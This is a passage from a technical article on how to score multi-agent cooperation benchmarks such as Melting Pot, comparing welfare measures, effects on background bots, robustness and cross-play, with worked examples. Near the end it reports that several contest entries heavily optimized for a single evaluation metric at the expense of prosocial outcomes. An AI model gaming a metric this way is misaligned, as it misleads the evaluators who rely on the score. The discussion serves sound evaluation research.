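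The product depends on where zero is set. If every player had 10 more points, the returns in the top two rows would become 16, 16, 10 and 14, 14, 13. Their products are 2,560 and 2,548, so the less equal group now has the higher product, although the differences between the players are the same. Negative returns cause a worse problem, because the product of two negative returns is positive.

Evaluators therefore have to choose a zero point. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each player's lowest possible payoff in the game before multiplying. This prevents negative numbers, and adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs no longer changes the result. But if the lowest possible payoff in the example were −10, the product would favour 6, 6, 0, as the last calculation showed.

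Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use a gentler version. For N players with returns R₁ to R_N, it is

W = ((1 + R₁) × (1 + R₂) × … × (1 + R_N))^(1/N) − 1,

with any negative return set to 0. In a game where returns below zero are common, they add 5 to each return beforehand. Taking the Nth root puts W on the same scale as the returns, so if everyone earns 50, W is 50. Adding 1 to each return means that a single zero no longer reduces the whole measure to zero. W is 2.7 for the group with returns of 6, 6 and 0, and 3.6 for the group with 4, 4 and 3.

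### How often the measures disagree

The choice may make little difference in simple games. Cobben and colleagues gave language models 1,535 high-stakes situations, such as a negotiation over autonomous weapons, each with the structure of a small two-player game. In 90 percent of them, the same outcomes were best whether welfare was measured by the sum, the minimum or the product. The exceptions were all games of Chicken, where an outcome in which one player gives way often had as high a sum as mutual cooperation. The researchers therefore reported only the sum in their main results.

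That is reasonable for a benchmark that tests how often models reach the best outcome, although the measures differed on which outcome was best in about two in five of the Chicken situations. Measures that share a best outcome can still rank the others differently. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the sum, the minimum and the product all rank mutual cooperation first. The sum ranks one-sided defection, worth 5 points in total, above mutual defection, worth 2. The minimum and the product reverse that order, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing. Most populations in Melting Pot fall short of the best outcome, so an evaluator needs to know how a measure ranks the others.

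The measures also diverge when a group divides its labour unevenly. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five agents on Clean Up with different social motives and reported the total return, the lowest return and Nash welfare. In the most productive group, each agent gained whenever the others' average reward rose. This group collected 1,530 apples, about 300 per agent, but its Nash welfare was only 70. Its two poorest members did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing.

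In another group, agents were penalized for earning either more or less than the others. This group collected about 12 percent fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples. Its Nash welfare was 270, equal to its average return. The total alone would rank this group below the one that leaves a member with nothing, and Nash welfare alone would rank it higher without showing that the fairer split came with about 12 percent fewer apples.

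Mohamed and colleagues averaged each agent's return over many episodes before they calculated any of these measures. This order changes the result when agents take turns. If two agents alternate between earning 10 and earning 0, the lowest return in every episode is 0, but each agent averages 5. Melting Pot evaluators would have to track individual agents to do this, because they draw new players for each episode.

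### Sanctions that lower the bots' returns

One objection to these measures is that they penalize legitimate sanctions, such as zapping the bots that over-harvest in Commons Harvest: Open.

Perolat and colleagues found that conflict can raise a group's total. They trained twelve selfish agents on an apple-harvesting game in which a player could remove another for 25 steps by hitting it with a beam. The agents first learned to harvest so fast that they destroyed the apple patches, and the group's total fell to less than half of what it collected when playing at random. They then learned to hit one another, and the total recovered to slightly above its original level while the patches lasted longer. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

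But the apples lasted longer because fewer players were on the map at any one time, not because players were punished for overharvesting. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did. A rise in the total can therefore come from punishing overharvesting or from driving other players off the land.

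Individual returns help to distinguish sanctions that protect a shared resource from exclusion. If a sanction protects the resource, the players that harvest with restraint should gain, including any bots among them. If only the focal players gain, exclusion is more likely. The scenario descriptions also help because they show whether the bots did anything that could justify a sanction.

Some games make sanctions look worse by deducting points for them directly. In the version of Clean Up that Wei and colleagues used, the target of a hit loses 50 points and the player who fires loses 1. Each hit lowers the total by 51 points, so it raises social welfare only if it leads to at least 52 extra apples. Their agents rarely punished free riders, which the researchers count as a limitation because punishment helps sustain cooperation among people.

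An evaluator could report the total both with and without these fines. Reporting only the total without them would make agents that constantly fined one another look harmless.

### Groups of unequal size

Another objection is that a total mostly reflects the larger group. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, when seven focal players defected on a lone bot, each focal player's return rose from 42 to 46 and the bot's fell from 42 to 0, but the total fell by only 4 percent.

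Reporting the focal and background means side by side solves this problem. If the evaluator needs a single number, the average of the two means is more sensitive than the total. In this example, it falls 45 percent, from 42 to 23. However, this average counts the lone bot as much as all seven focal players together, so a large benefit to those seven could fail to offset a moderate loss to the bot.

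The minimum and the product don't have this problem in the example, since both fall to 0 when the bot gets nothing. But they also fall to 0 when any other player has a return of 0, even an idle bot in Territory that would have earned nothing no matter who it played with.

### A scale for the bots' returns

An evaluator also needs separate references for the bots' returns before averaging them across games. Leibo and colleagues applied the comparison rule, so a score of 1 means only that no other tested agent was better for the bots, and all of the agents may have harmed them.

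Using the random agent and the exploiter as references would be worse, because the exploiter learns to raise its own return, not the bots'. In the example of a visitor among seven cooperators, each bot earns 36 points from the other bots, plus 6 if the visitor cooperates or 0 if it defects. With the random agent, which has only three encounters in all, each bot earns about 36.64. If the random agent defines 0 and the defecting exploiter defines 1, a visitor that always cooperates is the best for the bots but gets by far the worst score: (42 − 36.64) / (36 − 36.64), or about −8.4.

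*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) rescales the total reward so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest totals the game allows, which removes the need for reference agents. It uses this scale to compare groups of 4 to 256 players that mix cooperative and selfish strategies. The method works when the limits are easy to calculate, which they aren't in a game like Clean Up. Even with known limits, the total doesn't show how much each player received.

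### The change in the bots' returns

A simpler solution is to report how much the bots' returns change when the tested agents replace a stated comparison group. If the bots average B with the tested agents and B₀ with the comparison group, the change is B − B₀. This involves no division, so it can't produce absurd values when two reference scores are nearly equal.

Reporting the change in the bots' returns also helps with bots that always earn little. An idle bot in Territory earns nothing whoever the focal players are, so the change is 0 and doesn't count against them. The altruistic cleaners in Clean Up earn little with any partners, so only a further drop would count against the focal players.

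The result depends on the comparison group. The table shows the change in each bot's return for the visitor among seven cooperators.

| In the visitor's place for comparison | Bots' return with it | Change if the visitor defects | Change if the visitor cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that always cooperates | 42 | −6 | 0 |
| The random agent | 36.64 | −0.64 | +5.36 |
| Nobody | 36 | 0 | +6 |

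In every row, the cooperative visitor is 6 points better for each bot than the defecting one, so the choice of comparison group doesn't change how the agents rank within a scenario. It does change whether defection looks harmful, because each bot earns as much with the defecting visitor as with the visitor's place empty, but 6 points less than with a cooperator. Comparing with an empty place shows whether the bots would be better off without the agent, and comparing with a cooperative agent shows whether the agent treats them as well as it could.

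*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on language models that run eight competing companies in a simulated market for 500 days. The researchers ran each market twice with the same random seed, once with a given model in charge of a company and once with a fixed set of business rules in its place. The other seven companies kept the same models and positions. They then split the change in the market's total profit into the change for that company and the change for its rivals.

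| Model | Change for its own company | Change for its seven rivals | Change for the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |

The two models brought their own companies similar gains and ranked first and second by company profit. A ranking by profit alone would not show that the rivals did better with Astra than with the fixed rules, and worse with Sol.

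These figures are averages over only three random seeds. Astra's effect on the market was positive in all three, while Sol's was negative in two. For one seed, Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison using a company that kept its initial settings as the baseline. Seven of the eight models still changed the market's total in the same direction as before, so the broad pattern did not depend on one choice of comparison. Effects on particular rivals were much less stable, and only four of the 56 pairings between a model and a rival showed a fairly consistent effect.

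Melting Pot evaluators could run the same comparison with the same bots and random seeds. They couldn't average the changes across games, because a point is worth more in some games than in others, but they could count the scenarios in which the bots ended up clearly worse off.

An agent can reliably leave the other players worse off without misconduct. For example, a company that wins customers by lowering its prices reduces its rivals' profits, and the market's total profit does not include what the customers gain.

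## Reporting robustness separately

The change in the bots' returns shows how the tested agents affect others. Robustness concerns how well the tested agents' own returns hold up when their co-players change. Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

| Property | Measure | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Holding up against defectors | Return with defecting bots, or exploitability | Cooperation that others can take advantage of |
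| Doing acceptably in the worst scenarios | Lowest score, or mean of the lowest quarter | Collapse in one social situation |
| Working in any proportion of the population | Return plotted against the number of focal players | Habits that work only in a majority or only in a minority |
| Coordinating with independently trained partners | Cross-play return | Conventions that only training partners share |

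A table in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) similarly matches measures to failures. Exploitability detects overfitting to a training opponent, cross-play detects "hidden handshakes and arbitrary conventions", and return with held-out partners detects overfitting to partners that trained alongside the agent. Melting Pot's main score is an average return with held-out partners, so it can detect overfitting to training partners, but the averaging can hide a failure with one kind of partner.

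### Holding up against defectors

Cooperative training can leave agents vulnerable. Leibo and colleagues reported in 2021 that defectors exploited the prosocial variants of OPRE and A3C in Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, although these variants had scored about as well in self-play as the selfish versions.

Suppose two players earn 4 points each if both hunt stag, a player who hunts stag alone earns 0, and a player who hunts hare earns 2 whatever the other does. One population always hunts stag. A second prefers stag but switches to hare when its partners do. Both earn 4 in self-play, but with partners that hunt hare, the first earns 0 and the second earns close to 2.

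The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. An overall average shows that prosocial training lowered the score, but not that it helped in one kind of game and hurt in another. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents need to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

Evaluators can already calculate a separate score for scenarios with defecting bots. Four of the 2023 contest's 22 public scenarios have free riders, unconditional defectors or aggressors (one in Clean Up, one in the prisoner's dilemma and two in Territory: Rooms). These four carry about 19 percent of the weight in a nested mean, so if an agent scored 0.5 lower in all of them, its average would fall by only about 0.10.

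*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports results separately for each type of partner. The researchers trained language models with Advantage Alignment, then paired them with copies of themselves, with an agent that always cooperates, and with an agent that always defects. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with their copies and with the cooperator, and defected against the defector.

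An average over these three partners could hide that pattern. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, an agent that plays this way earns 3 points per encounter with its own copy, 3 with the cooperator and 1 with the defector. An agent that always defects earns 1 with its own copy, 5 with the cooperator and 1 with the defector, so both agents average 2.33.

Defecting bots test only the forms of defection their designers thought of. An evaluator measures *exploitability* by training a new opponent against the finished agent. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is how much more that opponent wins than it could against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock ties with a copy of itself but loses every time to an opponent that learns to play paper.

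Melting Pot's exploiters don't measure how robust an agent is to opponents trained against it, because they train against the bots instead. In games that are not zero-sum, an opponent that maximizes its own return may gain nothing by lowering the agent's return, so evaluators would need to report how far the agent's own return falls.

### Doing acceptably in the worst scenarios

A mean and a minimum can rank the same algorithms differently. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compares both measures on two cooking maps, using the published Melting Pot 2.0 results. It also estimates each algorithm's *regret*, the gap between its return and the best possible return, in every scenario.

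| Algorithm | Mean return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRE | 102.3 | 14.6 | 292.7 |
| ACB | 82.4 | 0.0 | 307.3 |
| V-MPO | 78.6 | 36.1 | 306.7 |

OPRE has the highest mean score and V-MPO the lowest, but V-MPO has the highest worst-scenario score. OPRE ranks first on regret, so two worst-case measures can rank the agents differently.

Villin and colleagues recommend the minimum when a very bad result would be unacceptable, as with a surgical robot. Regret is more useful when some scenarios are hopeless. If a bot makes cooking impossible, every agent has a minimum of 0, so the minimum can't distinguish between them. Regret in that scenario is also 0 for every agent, so the largest regret comes from a scenario where the agent could have done better. But calculating regret requires an estimate of the best possible return, and that estimate has all the problems that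 exploiters have.

An agent can have a high minimum return without cooperating. Villin and colleagues also tested agents on a three-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection pays 1 point per round. An agent that always defects gets at least 3 points in total, and no agent can get more than 3 from a partner that always defects. The researchers' method for maximizing the minimum return produced an agent that mostly defected and had a minimum return of 3.00.

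With 512 unfamiliar partners, this agent also had the highest mean, 8.34, but its largest regret was 9.00. It had trained mostly with the pure defector, so it had hardly learned to play with a cooperator. An agent trained to minimize regret had a slightly lower mean (7.96) and minimum (2.78), but its largest regret was only 4.35.

Some poor results are also unavoidable. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-step task in which two agents each pick one of two objects and succeed only if they pick different ones. If one test partner always picks the first object and another always picks the second, no agent can always succeed with both.

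### Working in any proportion of the population

An evaluator can test this property by keeping the type of bot fixed and varying the number of focal players. The table shows this for the eight-player prisoner's dilemma with bots that always defect, again assuming two encounters per pair and the simplified payoffs.

| Focal players | Always cooperate | Cooperate only with their own side | Always defect |
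|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 18 | 26 | 14 |
| 6 | 30 | 34 | 14 |
| 8 | 42 | 42 | 14 |

The contest's public scenario with unconditional defectors has six focal players. With that many, always cooperating scores 30 and always defecting scores 14. But with three or fewer focal players, always cooperating scores lower than always defecting, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

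A population can get a high average score in Melting Pot by doing very well as resident and badly as visitor, or the reverse, although Trivedi and colleagues write that a high score requires doing well as both. Comparing the average score in each mode is also unreliable, because the resident and visitor scenarios often use different bots. Clean Up comes closest to providing a curve of score against the number of focal players, because its public scenarios include cautious bots with two, five and six focal players.

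Evaluators need two tests when focal players fill every place. One draws each player separately from the trained population, so specialists can make up for one another's gaps. The other, the universalization test, removes this help by filling every place with copies of one player. It revealed that OPRE's agents had a fixed division of labour in the chemistry game, even though they had done well both in self-play and with bots.

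Universalization involves no unfamiliar players, so developers could train their agents for it directly. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat it more as a way to diagnose problems than as a test of generalization.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* varies the population in much smaller steps. Willis and colleagues had three language models write strategies for three games, with instructions to favour either the group ("Collective") or the individual player ("Selfish"). The models then turned each strategy into code. For groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players, the researchers tested every possible mix of one model's Collective and Selfish strategies, with 200 random draws for each mix. They recorded each group's total reward on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier.

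Groups from all three models generally did worse as the share of Selfish strategies grew, but the decline came at different points. In a public goods game, where contributions grow and everyone shares the proceeds, welfare collapsed in the Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini groups when the Collective share was around 40 percent. The Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish.

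Group size could reverse the comparison between models. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix. In groups of 64, they reached only 0.5 even when every strategy was Collective, while the other two models' Collective strategies did well at every group size. This failure would not have shown up in a benchmark that used only small groups.

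More cooperation did not always raise welfare. In a third game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute, and each player then receives 2 points. Players who don't contribute also keep 1 point, whether or not the group succeeds. With 64 players, the highest total is 160, when exactly 32 contribute, and the lowest is 33, when 31 contribute, one too few. If everyone contributes, the total is 128 and the welfare score is (128 − 33) / (160 − 33), or 0.75. Welfare in this game therefore peaked when about half the strategies were Collective.

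The mix can also change over time. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who copied the models and instructions that earned others more. In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with Selfish strategies, and welfare in the disaster game fell to 0.23, slightly less than the 0.24 a group gets if nobody contributes. An agent that does well by exploiting others while it is in the minority may therefore attract imitators until its strategy stops working.

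These experiments measured total reward, and the tests of every possible mix used strategies from only one model at a time. For Melting Pot, evaluators would instead plot focal return and use held-out bots.

### Coordinating with independently trained partners

Agents can also fail with partners that share their goals. In *cross-play*, an evaluator pairs agents from separate training runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares cross-play with self-play on Overcooked V2, a set of cooperative cooking tasks. On one layout, agents trained by self-play earned 172 points with their training partners but only 36 with agents from other runs of the same algorithm. On another, the score fell from 154 to −55.

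The researchers also had language models write programs to play the game. On the layout where ordinary self-play agents fell from 172 to 36, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 198 in self-play and 197 with partners produced in separate runs. Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in self-play (207) but lower with partners from separate runs (174).

Even good cross-play between runs of one method doesn't show that agents can work with outsiders. Chirra and colleagues tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints and can score up to 25. They paired the agents with a bot that follows conventions used by human players.

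| Method | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With the outside bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |

Agents trained by self-play with extra randomness did nearly perfectly when paired with agents from other runs, but very poorly when paired with the bot. The separate runs had apparently settled on compatible conventions that differed from the bot's.

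Melting Pot 2.0 trained each algorithm three times, so evaluators could mix agents from different runs without more training. In the contest, they could also have paired different teams' entries. The 23 entries in the final evaluation would make 253 pairs for each game, not counting variations in how many places each team fills.

### Is it worth reporting more than one number?

A contest needs a single ranking to award prizes, and four robustness measures may give four different winners. In a research paper, more measures also make selective reporting easier. If two methods are equally good and the four measures are independent, each method has a 94 percent chance of beating the other on at least one. Selective reporting is less of a problem if the benchmark's designers fix the measures in advance and require every paper to report all of them.

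Estimates of the worst case are also noisy and biased downwards, because the lowest score is often partly bad luck. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.70 in every scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between episodes. Its lowest measured score would average about 0.60 after 80 episodes of each of 51 scenarios, and about 0.32 after four episodes of each of 22 scenarios.

The mean of the lowest quarter is less biased, at about 0.64 and 0.45 in these two cases. An evaluator can also use half of the episodes to find the worst scenario and the other half to measure the agent's score in it, which removes the bias from that score.

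Extra measures may also leave the choice of method unchanged. In the *ROTATE* experiments, the researchers' method had the highest mean return on five of six cooperative tasks and the highest worst-case return on the same five. But all the test partners were competent and shared the agent's goal. Rankings by mean and by minimum are more likely to differ in Melting Pot, where some bots defect.

The strongest evidence for reporting separate figures comes from the 2023 contest. Trivedi and colleagues say that several high-performing entries "heavily optimized for the single evaluation metric", even when this made joint outcomes less prosocial. Teams could also optimize for several measures, but would find it harder to raise one by sacrificing another.

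A worst-case score also remains useful when the mix of situations changes. The mean depends on how the scenarios are weighted, and in Melting Pot that weighting is partly arbitrary. The minimum, unlike the mean, is a lower bound on an agent's average under any weighting of the same scenarios. This bound doesn't cover new scenarios that are very different from the tested ones.

### A sample report for two agents

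Suppose two agents, P and Q, play eight scenarios with four kinds of bots. Their normalized scores are as follows.

| Bots | P as visitor | P as resident | Q as visitor | Q as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Reciprocators | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Defectors | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A mixture | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both agents average 0.70. A fuller report could add their cross-play results and the effect on the bots.

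| Figure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Mean with defecting bots | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Mean as resident | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mean as visitor | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Self-play | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cross-play with other training runs | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Scenarios where the bots earn clearly less than with a cooperative agent | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

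P does best when visiting cooperators and worst when visiting defectors, and it often leaves the bots worse off. Q's scores vary less and it is better for the bots, but it depends more on familiar conventions. The visitor means, 0.60 for P and 0.65 for Q, barely show how badly P does among defectors, so splitting the average by mode is not enough.

Separate columns preserve all of this and let readers choose according to their needs, but they don't give an overall ranking. Someone who expects hostile co-players would prefer Q, while someone who has to combine agents from different developers might prefer P.

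*A minimum standard plus a ranking* does name a winner. The organizers could require a lowest-quarter mean of at least 0.40 and allow clear harm to the bots in at most two scenarios, then rank the qualifying agents by their mean scores. Q would qualify but P would not. Requiring a cross-play score of 0.60 instead would reverse that result, so the organizers need to justify each standard before the contest. A strict cutoff also treats 0.39 and 0.41 very differently, although the difference may be noise, so the organizers could run more episodes for agents close to the cutoff.

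*A weighted composite* avoids cutoffs but lets a high score on one measure make up for a failure on another. With 50 percent of the weight on the overall mean, 25 percent on the lowest quarter and 25 percent on cross-play, an agent could offset a fall of 0.4 in its lowest-quarter mean by raising its overall mean by 0.2. The ranking also depends on the weights. Q scores 0.61 and P scores 0.60 under these weights, but moving 5 percentage points from the lowest quarter to cross-play raises P to 0.625 and leaves Q at 0.61.

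A minimum standard plus a ranking suits a contest best, because an agent that fails the standard can't make up for it with points elsewhere. Research papers don't have to name a winner, so they can report every column and leave the weighting to readers.
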